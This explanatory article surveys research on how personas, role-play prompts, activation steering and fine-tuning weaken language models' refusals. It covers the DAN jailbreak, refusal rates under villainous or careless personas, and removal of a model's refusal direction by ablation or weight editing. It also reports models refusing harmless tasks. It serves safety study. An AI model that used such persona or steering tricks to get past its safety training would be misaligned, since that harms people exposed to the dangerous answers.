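# Role-play, simulated minds and the safety training of language models

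## Safety training, personas and theory of mind

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer as one character, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. The same models can play other characters when asked, and they can often work out what the people in a story know, want or wrongly believe. AI safety researchers study whether these abilities weaken the training that makes the assistant refuse. For example, a user might ask the model to play a villain and get an answer that the assistant would have withheld. Training a model on a villain's lines might also change how it behaves as the assistant.

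### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), where w₁…wₙ is the context, the text so far. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error. To generate text, a program draws one token from the trained network's predicted distribution, adds it to the context and repeats.

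This objective does not favour any one speaker. The data includes novels, forum quarrels and political speeches, and to predict each of them well, a model has to infer who is talking and how that person would continue. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a mystery novel that stops just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the next word, a model has to have followed the plot. Pretraining therefore produces a base model, which can continue text in a great many voices but has no default one. This makes it awkward to use. Given only a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because runs of similar questions are common on the internet.

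The first remedy was to lay the text out as a dialogue, with the question under the label "User" and a blank under the label "Assistant", so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Placing sample conversations in front helps further, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a version from 2021 that used fourteen of them. Both techniques change only the text to be continued and leave the model's weights as they were.

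Post-training, the second stage, changes the model's weights. OpenAI described an influential recipe in early 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company first trained a base model on chat sessions written by people. It then had 40 contractors rank alternative answers, and used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers they preferred. OpenAI wanted the model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", a description of an assistant that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had proposed in late 2021. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave harmlessly. After post-training, the model responds as the assistant without needing sample dialogues in its prompt.

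Shanahan and his co-authors wrote a few months after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users and professed love for one of them. They wanted a way to describe such episodes without attributing a human mind to the program. They proposed that the assistant is itself a role, and that a chat model is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath.

The model also does not settle on a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a language model need not pick one. It produces answers that fit its earlier answers, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object. Similarly, the context at any moment fits a range of characters, which the paper calls simulacra, and each new line narrows or shifts that range. A user can therefore lead the model,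 on purpose or by accident, into a part that its designers never intended.

That paper dealt mainly with base models, so it left open how firmly post-training holds a model to one character. Later work, including the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues and *The Assistant Axis* (2026), still treats the assistant as one of many characters a model can play. Researchers now treat the strength of that hold as an experimental question, and testing it requires a way to measure it.

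### Counting refusals and failures

In the standard test, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and examine its responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe. "Attack" is a term from computer security, but here it can cover even a plain harmful question without any trick. If a model answers 200 harmful requests once each and the judge labels 34 of the answers unsafe, the attack success rate is 17%.

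When the attack success rate is 17%, the reported refusal rate can be lower than 83%, because some harmless answers are not explicit refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, grades responses on five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal (which seems to engage but redirects or holds back), partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. It counts the last three as harmful. If 150 of 200 answers were explicit refusals and 16 were indirect, a researcher who counted only the explicit ones would report a refusal rate of 75% and an attack success rate of 17%, with the remaining 8% in neither category.

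Papers also differ in what they count. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of giving a model a personality, counts unsafe responses, while *PERSONA* (2026), which presents a method of personality control, counts the prompts that draw an unsafe response. The two rates are the same when each prompt is answered once, but they can differ widely when each is answered several times. If 20 prompts are answered ten times each and 34 of the 200 responses are unsafe, the rate per response is 17%. Those 34 responses could come from as few as four prompts or from all 20, so the rate per prompt could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Such differences are one reason why Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against ranking systems by rates from separate studies.

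The judge is a function J that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the average of J. Researchers want to know the average of s, the verdict that an ideal expert would give under a well-chosen definition of harm, and they use J as a stand-in for s. The judge can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so most large studies use another language model. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify content as safe or unsafe, and had three people label 100 responses as a check.

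An automated judge can call a harmless answer unsafe (a false positive) or a harmful one safe (a false negative). *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists several causes. Tone sways the verdict, so an apology at the start of an answer may change it. Some attacks make a model produce garbled text unlike the judge's training examples, and a judge that works well on one model's prose may work badly on another's. A judge can also count an attack as successful when the resulting instructions sound dangerous but would never work. Whether this is an error depends partly on how harm is defined, since the paper's own human labellers marked a useless recipe as harmful if the model had evidently tried to comply.

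The audit corrects for false positives by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that people confirm. If people confirmed 17 of the 34 verdicts, the rate would fall from 17% to 8.5%. The corrected rate would still leave out harmful answers that the judge missed.

Experiments on personas seem especially exposed to these errors, because a persona changes the tone of a response. A judge may mark a villain's threats as unsafe even though they contain nothing anyone could use, and may pass dangerous advice from a courteous character. Even a judge that makes no mistakes can only apply the definition of harm it is given. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which is perfectly precise but has nothing to do with safety. They also object, more practically, that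 most studies treat safety and refusal as the same thing, which other researchers increasingly question.

### Four ways to give a model a persona

A persona is a character, with traits and a manner of speaking, that a model is made to play, though the character need not be detailed. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use the word for any consistent pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares three ways to produce a persona: prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Prompting has two forms that are worth treating separately, making four methods in all.

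The simplest way to give a model a persona is a system prompt, a block of text that a developer places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, it is a personality description of about 50 words. The description does not change the model's weights. The persona lasts only while the description remains in the context, and a new conversation without it starts from the model's default. The same is true of a role that a user sets up in an ordinary message.

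Example dialogues show how the character behaves, either in place of a description or alongside one. Li and colleagues add five short, harmless exchanges that display the character's traits. This relies on base models' tendency to continue in the same vein as the text so far, which is central to Shanahan and colleagues' account. Here too, the effect lasts only as long as the context.

Activation steering leaves the prompt alone and intervenes in the computation. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces vectors of numbers, the activations. To find a direction for a trait such as agreeableness, Li and colleagues run the model on 200 contrasting pairs of texts, high in the trait and low in it, and take the difference between the average activations for the two sides. They scale the result to length one, which gives a vector v. During generation they replace the activation h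 at a chosen layer with

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A minus sign pushes towards the opposite trait, and for a persona with several traits they add up the separate vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers, they do this at layers 8 to 15.

Steering does not alter the weights, which *BILLY* (2025), a paper on steering models for creative writing, lists among its advantages. It also does not depend on any words in the context. The direct effect stops when the operator stops adding the vector, but the text the model wrote under steering remains in the conversation, and the model continues to predict from it.

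Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, is the only one of the four that puts the persona into the weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) use it to try to replace the assistant's default character, so that no prompt is needed. They describe a new character, such as a sarcastic or malicious one, in about ten first-person statements and put these in the system prompt of a second model, the teacher. The teacher answers a set of prompts in character, and the model in training, the student, answers the same prompts without instructions. Training then makes the teacher's kind of answer more probable and the student's own less so. Next, the student writes descriptions of itself and holds conversations with itself as the new character, and trains on 12,000 of these texts. Such a persona is present at the start of every conversation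 until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights.

### Theory of mind and three uses of it

Playing a character well requires some grasp of what the character knows, which is part of what psychologists call theory of mind. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, defines theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict what they will do, and traces the term to a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff.

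The classic test of theory of mind is a false-belief story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket. To answer correctly, one has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is, and base the answer on what Sally thinks.

Fiction often contains such gaps between what is true and what a character believes. Marks and colleagues include a short story completed by a base model in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model needs to keep some record of what David knows and Linda doesn't. Base models get a lot of practice at this because much of what people write is about other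 people.

A model can use this ability in different ways, which discussions of "simulating" an agent tend not to distinguish. One is to state what another agent thinks. If a swindler takes Anne's place, for example, a user may ask what he expects his victim to believe, and the model may reply, as the assistant, that he expects her to trust a forged receipt. Nguyen notes that most tests of theory of mind in language models consist of question answering, so they measure little besides this use.

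The user may instead ask for the message that the swindler sends. The model then writes in the first person as the swindler, and its output may contain the lie itself. It probably needs the same understanding of the victim as before, but someone could send this text to a real victim.

Finally, a developer may collect thousands of the swindler's messages and fine-tune a model on them. This changes the model's weights, whereas reading about the swindler or speaking for him in a conversation does not. What the model learns may depend on how the training examples present the messages. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act.

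### Two meanings of "erode"

The claim that role-play erodes safety training can mean two things, which require different tests. The model may refuse less while it is playing a role, or the assistant may refuse less afterwards, in a new conversation where nobody has mentioned a role.

In a hypothetical test, a model with no persona gives unsafe answers to 4 of 200 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 2%. With a villain persona in the system prompt, it gives 34, or 17%. When the researcher deletes the prompt and sends the same requests in new conversations, the count returns to 4, so the persona reduced refusals only while it was in the context. If the researcher then fine-tunes the model on the villain's lines and it gives 20 unsafe answers, or 10%, with no persona in the context, the assistant itself has changed. That change is lasting and affects every user of that copy of the model,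 including those who have never asked for a story.

The best-known early example is of the temporary kind. In December 2022, users began telling ChatGPT to pretend to be "DAN", a character exempt from its rules, and got answers it was supposed to withhold. They had to set up the character again in every new chat.

In a long conversation, a character's words stay in the context after the user has dropped the role, and they may continue to influence the replies. This effect is still temporary, however long it lasts, if a new conversation clears it. It becomes lasting when somebody trains a model on the transcripts. Maiya and colleagues do this deliberately, using a system prompt to give the teacher model a character and then training that character into the student's weights. A developer who trains on chat logs that include role-play could do the same by accident.

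## How much refusal falls when a model is given a persona

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of what a persona does to a chat model. The researchers used the system prompt to make gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, speak as each of 90 personas. Most were historical figures, but nine were descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". The researchers asked the model, in each role, to say something, usually something bad, about a country, a religion, a profession or another target. They collected five answers to each request, scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automated classifier, Perspective API, and kept the highest score. They also estimated how often the model answered at all.

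With no persona, the model answered 13% of the time, with an average toxicity of 0.11. As "a bad person", it answered 96% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.62. In dictator roles, it averaged 86% and 0.40. As "a good person", its toxicity was only 0.06, lower than with no persona. In businessperson roles, it answered 52% of the time, four times as often as with no persona, but its toxicity rose only to 0.15. A persona can evidently make a model readier to answer without making its answers much more toxic.

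These results concern insults from a model now long out of date, and insults don't give anyone the means to do anything dangerous. People have also used persona prompts to get past refusals of dangerous requests, and Li and colleagues cite several papers on doing this at scale.

### Twenty-five personalities on four models

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of harmful answers. They built 25 profiles from the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten profiles set one trait high or low and leave the others moderate. Another ten combine traits, such as a "Reckless Antagonist" who is low in both conscientiousness and agreeableness. Four imitate the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, separately and together. The last is a neutral baseline.

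The researchers set these profiles by system prompt, by system prompt plus example exchanges, and by steering. They then sent the model about 380 harmful requests in eight domains: medicine, finance and law, cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, discrimination and manipulation. A "condition" is one persona, set in one way and tested on one domain. They ran each prompted condition three times and each steered condition once, leaving out the neutral profile, on four models. This gives

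4 × (25 × 2 × 8 × 3 + 24 × 8) = 5,568

judged conditions. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent. Apart from the neutral column, each figure is an average over the other 24 personas.

| Model | Neutral profile, system prompt | Personas, system prompt | Personas, prompt plus examples | Personas, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
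| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

A persona in the system prompt added between 14 and 25 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely between personas. On Llama, they ranged from 2.7% for high agreeableness to 41.4% for low conscientiousness. The low-conscientiousness prompt describes someone careless, disorganised, impulsive and sloppy. It doesn't mention crime or any wish to hurt people, but it was the riskiest or second-riskiest single trait on all four models. On Gemma, the riskiest persona overall was psychopathy, at 53.3%.

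The personas that were worse for one model were largely worse for the others too. Under system prompts, the rankings for every pair of models had a Spearman's ρ between 0.71 and 0.96, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means one reverses the other.

The averages are a weaker guide to personas in ordinary use. Nine of the 24 profiles are low in conscientiousness, and the researchers pushed every trait to an extreme to get a clear signal. A mix with fewer careless or callous characters would have lowered the averages. For a merely talkative, energetic persona (high extraversion), the rate was 5.6% on Llama, about 12% on the two Qwen models and 19.3% on Gemma. These rates are still higher than the neutral profile's, but by much less.

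Traits do not fully explain how risky a persona is. The Machiavellian and narcissistic profiles have identical trait settings but differ in name and in their example exchanges. Under system prompts, which contain no examples, narcissism was riskier on Llama (35.0% against 23.5%) and Machiavellianism was riskier on Gemma (51.3% against 39.9%). A "Calm Authority" persona with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism reached 47.8% on Gemma, though each of those traits by itself stayed below 20%. Finding out whether a persona is safe probably requires testing it, since judging it by its individual traits can give the wrong answer.

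The subject of the request also matters. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and the smaller Qwen model, the rate under system prompts was highest for cybersecurity (36.5%) and misinformation (32.2%). Most failures in these two domains consisted of a disclaimer followed by the requested content. Of the responses about violence that the judge had labelled unsafe, Li and colleagues classed 38% as refusals, so some of the measured harm may come from the judge's errors. In a separate check on 1,500 responses, the judge agreed with the majority of three automated classifiers 90.5% of the time. Errors on that scale matter little when a persona scores 40%, but they make it hard to interpret a difference between 3% and 5%.

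Adding example exchanges lowered the rate sharply on Llama and Gemma but only slightly on Qwen. To test whether showing a character in harmless situations makes it safer to play, the researchers replaced the examples on Llama with neutral ones and removed the persona description. The rate was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% baseline, so harmless examples seem to lower it somewhat on their own. However, all 25 versions should have behaved alike with no persona left in the prompt, yet the version labelled low conscientiousness reached 9.1% while the safest stayed below 1%. Some persona content may have remained in the prompts, so the control is weak evidence for how much of the drop the examples caused.

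### A safe persona that steering makes unsafe

The "Conscientious Cooperator", a persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness, drew unsafe responses from Llama 3.7% of the time when used as a system prompt, about the same as the neutral profile. When Li and colleagues instead steered the model's activations towards the same two traits, the rate rose in all eight domains and reached 81.8% overall, the highest for any persona in their study. For low conscientiousness, the riskiest persona when prompted, steering lowered the unsafe response rate from 41.4% to 29.5%.

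One test request is for ways to plagiarise without getting caught. When prompted to be the Cooperator, the model politely refuses, but when steered towards that persona, it calls plagiarism a vital part of academic work and begins a numbered list of strategies. The low-conscientiousness persona has the opposite effect, with the model giving some half-hearted tips when prompted and declining when steered. The researchers argue that this is partly because Llama's direction for conscientiousness points away from its direction for refusal.

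To test whether steering simply applies a persona more strongly than a prompt does, the researchers first varied the steering strength α from 0.25 to 2 for five personas. At 0.25 the average attack success rate was only 11.3%, but the order of the five personas was nearly the reverse of their order under prompts (ρ = −0.90). At every strength, the Cooperator was at least as unsafe as the careless persona.

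They then tried to make the traits equally strong under steering and prompting. A separate language model rated how strongly the traits came through in answers to 50 everyday questions. The steering strength that best matched the prompts on average was 1.0, the value already in use, and at that strength the Cooperator's rate was again 81.8%. A strength of 0.75 fitted this persona slightly better, but that difference seems too small to explain a jump from under 4% to over 80%.

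The broader claim that steering reverses the ranking of personas has less support. Across all 24 personas on Llama, the correlation was ρ = −0.37 (p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold). On Gemma, it was slightly positive.

Steering also did much less on the other models. On Gemma, every steered persona scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, close to the neutral profile's 10.7%, and on the larger Qwen model none exceeded 5.2%. Results on the smaller Qwen model varied more, with the Cooperator at 23.5% and a "Competitive Achiever" at 44.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety mechanisms of Gemma and the larger Qwen model resist this kind of interference. But they matched the steering strength only on Llama. They added vectors of the same length to every model, and such a vector makes a smaller relative change where the activations are larger. They themselves raised α to 4 on larger models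 to get measurable effects. The low rates on Gemma and Qwen could therefore mean either that safety training held up well or that the steering was weak.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, so in principle it could detect a harmful request whatever character it is playing. Li and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, on ten of the personas. Under prompting, the overall attack success rates were 17.9% for the DeepSeek model and 15.2% for QwQ.

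These figures average two methods. With the system prompt alone, the rates were 21.5% and 23.3%, within the range of the four standard models. The conditions with example exchanges brought the averages below those of most of the standard models. The set of personas was also smaller and included the neutral one. These results give little evidence that reasoning protects a model, at least against a persona in a system prompt.

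The two models behaved differently under steering. At α = 4, the DeepSeek model gave unsafe responses 28.8% of the time even in the neutral condition, compared with 60.0% as the Cooperator and 9.4% as the careless persona. In a smaller test at α = 1, the Cooperator again gave more unsafe responses than the careless persona, at 51.2% against 33.8%. QwQ averaged 9.3%, with little difference between personas. DeepSeek's chains of thought were considerably longer than QwQ's, so longer reasoning did not prevent unsafe responses. QwQ's chains of thought more often referred to a policy or reversed an initial move towards complying. The researchers counted these events by matching patterns of words, and they offer the link to safety only as a hypothesis.

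### A persona that raises refusal

All these averages describe personas that someone chose with risk in mind. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) includes one with the opposite purpose, a "Safety Monitor" who specializes in spotting dangerous requests, holds firm against real harm and avoids needless refusals. Adding this description to the system prompt of Qwen2.5-7B raised its refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on the paper's version of JailbreakBench, a set of 79 prompts that try to get a model past its refusals. A version of the persona about five tokens long produced half the gain.

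The model refused 56 of the 79 prompts instead of 42 (53.2%). The gain depends somewhat on the baseline. The refusal rate was also 53.2% with an empty system prompt, but 55.7% with Qwen's default prompt, which calls the model a helpful assistant. In the paper's main comparison, the model refused 69.6% of prompts with the persona, 11 more prompts than with the default prompt.

The persona's effect varied across other models and tests. On Llama-3.1-8B it raised refusal from 19.0% to 29.1% on JailbreakBench and from 66.5% to 79.0% on HarmBench, a larger set of 400 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B the JailbreakBench rate stayed at 68.4%, and the gains on the other two tests were small because the model already refused more than 93% of their requests. Two small reasoning models refused almost nothing with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to later training that erased the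 models' safety training, leaving the persona nothing to strengthen. However, they cut responses off at 256 tokens, and the reasoning models may not have reached an answer by then.

The experiment has two further weaknesses. By default, each model, including Qwen, classified its own responses as refusals or non-refusals. The researchers also did not test whether the Safety Monitor refused harmless requests, which is the obvious risk with such a character.

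The 12 personas, most of which had little to do with safety, included a mathematician, a software engineer, a storyteller and a "maximally compliant" assistant. Averaged over all 12 personas and three safety tests, the refusal rate on each of the three instruction-tuned models was within one point of the rate with no persona. The average depends on the kind of persona tested, since Li and colleagues found 14 to 25 points of harm when averaging over reckless and manipulative characters.

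All the changes described so far are temporary. Hu and colleagues also tried to make the benefits of expert personas permanent, with a method called PRISM. They did not simply use the personas all the time, because expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% at best.

In PRISM, the model writes questions suited to each persona and answers each one with and without the persona prompt. It then compares the two answers in both orders and keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times. PRISM trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce these winning answers without the prompt, and a gate decides whether to use the adapter for each request. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the average refusal rate over the three safety tests from 60.3% to 63.7%, compared with 67.3% for the Safety Monitor prompt. On Llama, the rate stayed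 at 52.9%, compared with 62.0% for the prompt.

### Whether any persona at all would lower refusal

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found a case where two opposite personas did not push refusal in opposite directions, as would be expected if a persona's content decided the direction of the effect. Bose reran classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In one of them, the minimal-group experiment, researchers assign people to groups on trivial grounds, such as a supposed preference for the painter Klee or Kandinsky, and ask them to divide points between the groups. People tend to favour their own group. The model often declined to take part.

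When the prompt named the experiment and used the painters, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona. Refusal fell to 2.5% with a one-sentence persona that was warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, and to 1.9% with a sceptical, independent-minded persona that was comfortable with disagreement. Bose ran three other versions of the task, with 160 trials for each combination of version and persona. Refusal fell in all three, from 10.0–19.4% without a persona to 0–4.4% with one.

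Bose warns against concluding that any assigned identity makes a model less inclined to refuse, because he tested only two personas and both came with personality traits. Separating the effect of having an identity from the effect of those traits would require a persona with no traits, such as a bare name. He also tested only one model, and the request was a harmless one, to divide points between imaginary art lovers. Refusing it protects nobody, so the personas may have removed excess caution without changing how the model responds to dangerous requests.

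The results of Li and colleagues bear on the same question and have a similar gap. On both Qwen models, all 24 prompted personas were less safe than the neutral profile, including the kind and conscientious ones. High agreeableness, for instance, scored about 10% on each model, against 2.8% and 4.3% for the neutral profile. But the neutral prompt describes the model as a helpful AI assistant, while the sample prompts for the other profiles describe it as a person with certain traits. The increase could come from the traits or from no longer describing the model as an assistant. On Llama and Gemma, high agreeableness was slightly safer than the neutral profile, so leaving the assistant role does not always raise the risk.

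Average rates can also conceal how much a persona changes. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, tested adversarial roles, benign roles and personality traits on three small models and used two measures. Let R(τ) be the refusal rate under persona τ and R(τ₀) the rate with none. The first measure is the average over all personas of

|R(τ) − R(τ₀)|,

which is the size of the shift in either direction. The second is the share of individual decisions that flip, from refusing to answering or the reverse.

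For harmful requests on Llama-3.2-3B, the average shift in refusal rate was 6.4 points, but 12.4% of decisions flipped. The shift is smaller because flips in opposite directions cancel out, which implies that an average persona flipped about nine decisions in a hundred one way and three the other. A persona that leaves the overall refusal rate unchanged may therefore still make the model answer some dangerous requests that it would otherwise have declined. Results for harmless requests were similar, with a shift of 6.9 points and 11.4% of decisions flipped. Cao found such shifts with benign roles as well as adversarial ones.

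### From small open models to frontier systems

Anyone can download all the models in these experiments except gpt-3.5-turbo, and most have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. None is a frontier model of 2026, so the rates cannot be used as estimates for the most capable current systems, which are trained differently and may respond to personas more weakly or in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that personas matter less as models improve. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and measured how often the models wrongly refused harmless tasks. Personas changed refusal rates less in more capable models. The choice of model and task also significantly affected refusals, and the researchers conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. The result is encouraging,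 but it covers only demographic personas and refusals of harmless tasks. A model that responds to harmless requests the same way regardless of its persona's religion could still answer dangerous ones when told to be reckless.

Larger size did not by itself protect models in Li and colleagues' experiments. Under system prompts, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse than the 9-billion one (28.9% against 25.2%), and Gemma, also with 27 billion parameters, did worst of all. This range of sizes is too narrow to show what happens in far larger models. The experiments also used single requests, so they did not test personas that develop over a long conversation.

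The steering results have a more definite limit, because steering requires access to a model's activations. Someone who has downloaded Llama can do it, but a user of a hosted chat service cannot. For closed models, the Cooperator's 81.8% matters mainly to developers and operators who might use steering to adjust a product's personality. They could steer it to be more conscientious and agreeable, test the same description only as a prompt, and miss the drop in refusals.

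The ranking of personas by risk seems to be the finding about prompts most likely to hold in larger models, since careless and callous characters were riskier than kind ones on models from three developers. The rates of unsafe responses varied far more between models. Given the same psychopathic persona and the same requests, Llama gave unsafe responses 27.6% of the time and Gemma 53.3%.

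## How a persona acts on refusal inside the model

A persona can change what a model refuses only by changing the activations from which the model computes its answer. Each layer reads a running vector of activations and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. In Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 4,096 entries. Researchers look for one direction in the space of these vectors that tracks refusal and for others that track character traits. They then test whether shifting the activations along a trait direction also shifts them along the refusal direction.

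### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the reply, where the model has read the whole request but has written nothing. For each layer and token position they averaged the activations over the harmful instructions to get μ, did the same over the harmless ones to get ν, and subtracted:

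r = μ − ν

Averaging removes most of the variation in topic, length and wording between individual requests, leaving the difference between the two sets. The method gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

They did this for 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they removed the component along r from the activations, the models answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These effects lasted only while the researchers intervened, but an equivalent edit to the weights made the loss of refusal permanent.

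After that edit, a prompt could still make some models behave safely. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of the test requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. On Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference (79.2% with it, 74.8% without). So in some models, text in the context can apparently influence refusal without r. This matters for personas because most consist of such text.

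The method also mixes harmfulness with refusal, because a harmful request differs from a harmless one both in its content and in that the model is about to refuse it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Zhao and others separated the two in 2025, finding a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow. A prompt that suppresses the refusal may still leave the model representing the request as harmful.

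### Several refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that r is not the only direction that controls refusal. They searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging, and found cones of them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all non-negative mixtures of a few basic directions, and every mixture controlled refusal to some degree. The cones had up to five dimensions, though the weakest mixtures became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

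In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 sets of prompts for different reasons a model might not answer, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond its abilities. They then computed a direction for each set. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, and several were close to unrelated. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

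Removing a direction exposed larger differences. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. A single refusal score therefore fairly summarises what happens when someone pushes a model towards or away from refusing harmful requests, but it leaves out much of how the model comes to refuse or comply.

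### A toy example

Suppose that a model refuses whenever its activation h scores at least 2.0 along the refusal direction r. The score is the dot product h·r, which measures how far h extends in the direction of r. Steering towards a persona direction v with strength α replaces h with h′ = h + αv, which changes the score to

h′·r = h·r + α(v·r).

The score therefore changes by α(v·r). If v and r both have length one, v·r is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

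Suppose a harmful request produces a refusal score of 3.0, which is high enough for the model to refuse. The persona direction leans slightly away from refusal, with v·r = −0.3, and the operator steers with α = 4. The score falls by 1.2, to 1.8, which is below the threshold, so the model complies. At α = 2 the score would fall only to 2.4, and the model would still refuse. Steering towards the opposite persona, −v, at α = 4 would raise the score to 4.2. The persona doesn't have to be evil for the model to comply, because a slight lean away from refusal is enough if the steering is strong.

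A real model has no fixed threshold, and the layers after the intervention alter the change. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the one from the averaging method. The formula implies that removing one should not affect the other. This held at the layer where the direction was removed, but in later layers removing either direction also weakened the other. A persona may therefore still affect refusal when v·r is near zero.

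### Trait directions compared with refusal

Runjin Chen and others introduced the term "persona vectors" for directions that track character traits in a 2025 paper, *Persona Vectors*. According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026), Chen's team extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy and evil and used them to steer behaviour. Zhong and Li extracted eight vectors of their own in four opposing pairs, such as hostile and patient, and computed each one separately. Steering towards the antisocial traits made answers more hostile, and steering towards the kind ones made them more emotionally attuned. The two vectors in a pair had roughly mirror-image effects, which would be unlikely if they merely disturbed the model.

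If the toy example describes what happens in real models, the cosine between a trait and refusal should predict how safe the steered model is. Li and colleagues measured these cosines on Llama-3.1-8B for the Big Five traits. The table shows each trait's cosine, averaged over the eight layers they steered, and the attack success rates for steering towards the trait's high and low ends.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Steered high (%) | Steered low (%) |
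|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77.2 | 29.5 |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| Openness | −0.12 | 81.0 | 40.7 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Neuroticism | +0.07 | 8.7 | 62.5 |

The results are decent support for the account. For four of the five traits, the end that points away from refusal was the more dangerous one. The exception, extraversion, has the cosine with the refusal direction that is closest to zero. Cosines that look this small can still matter, because Zhong and Li's comparisons with a random direction all gave values below 0.045, and Li and colleagues add their vectors at eight layers in a row, so the effects add up.

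The account explains the size of the effects less well. On this account, steering towards low conscientiousness should move the model towards refusal and make it safer than with no steering. Instead, the rate rose from between 3 and 4% to 29.5%. Even with high neuroticism, the safest setting in the table, the rate was 8.7%.

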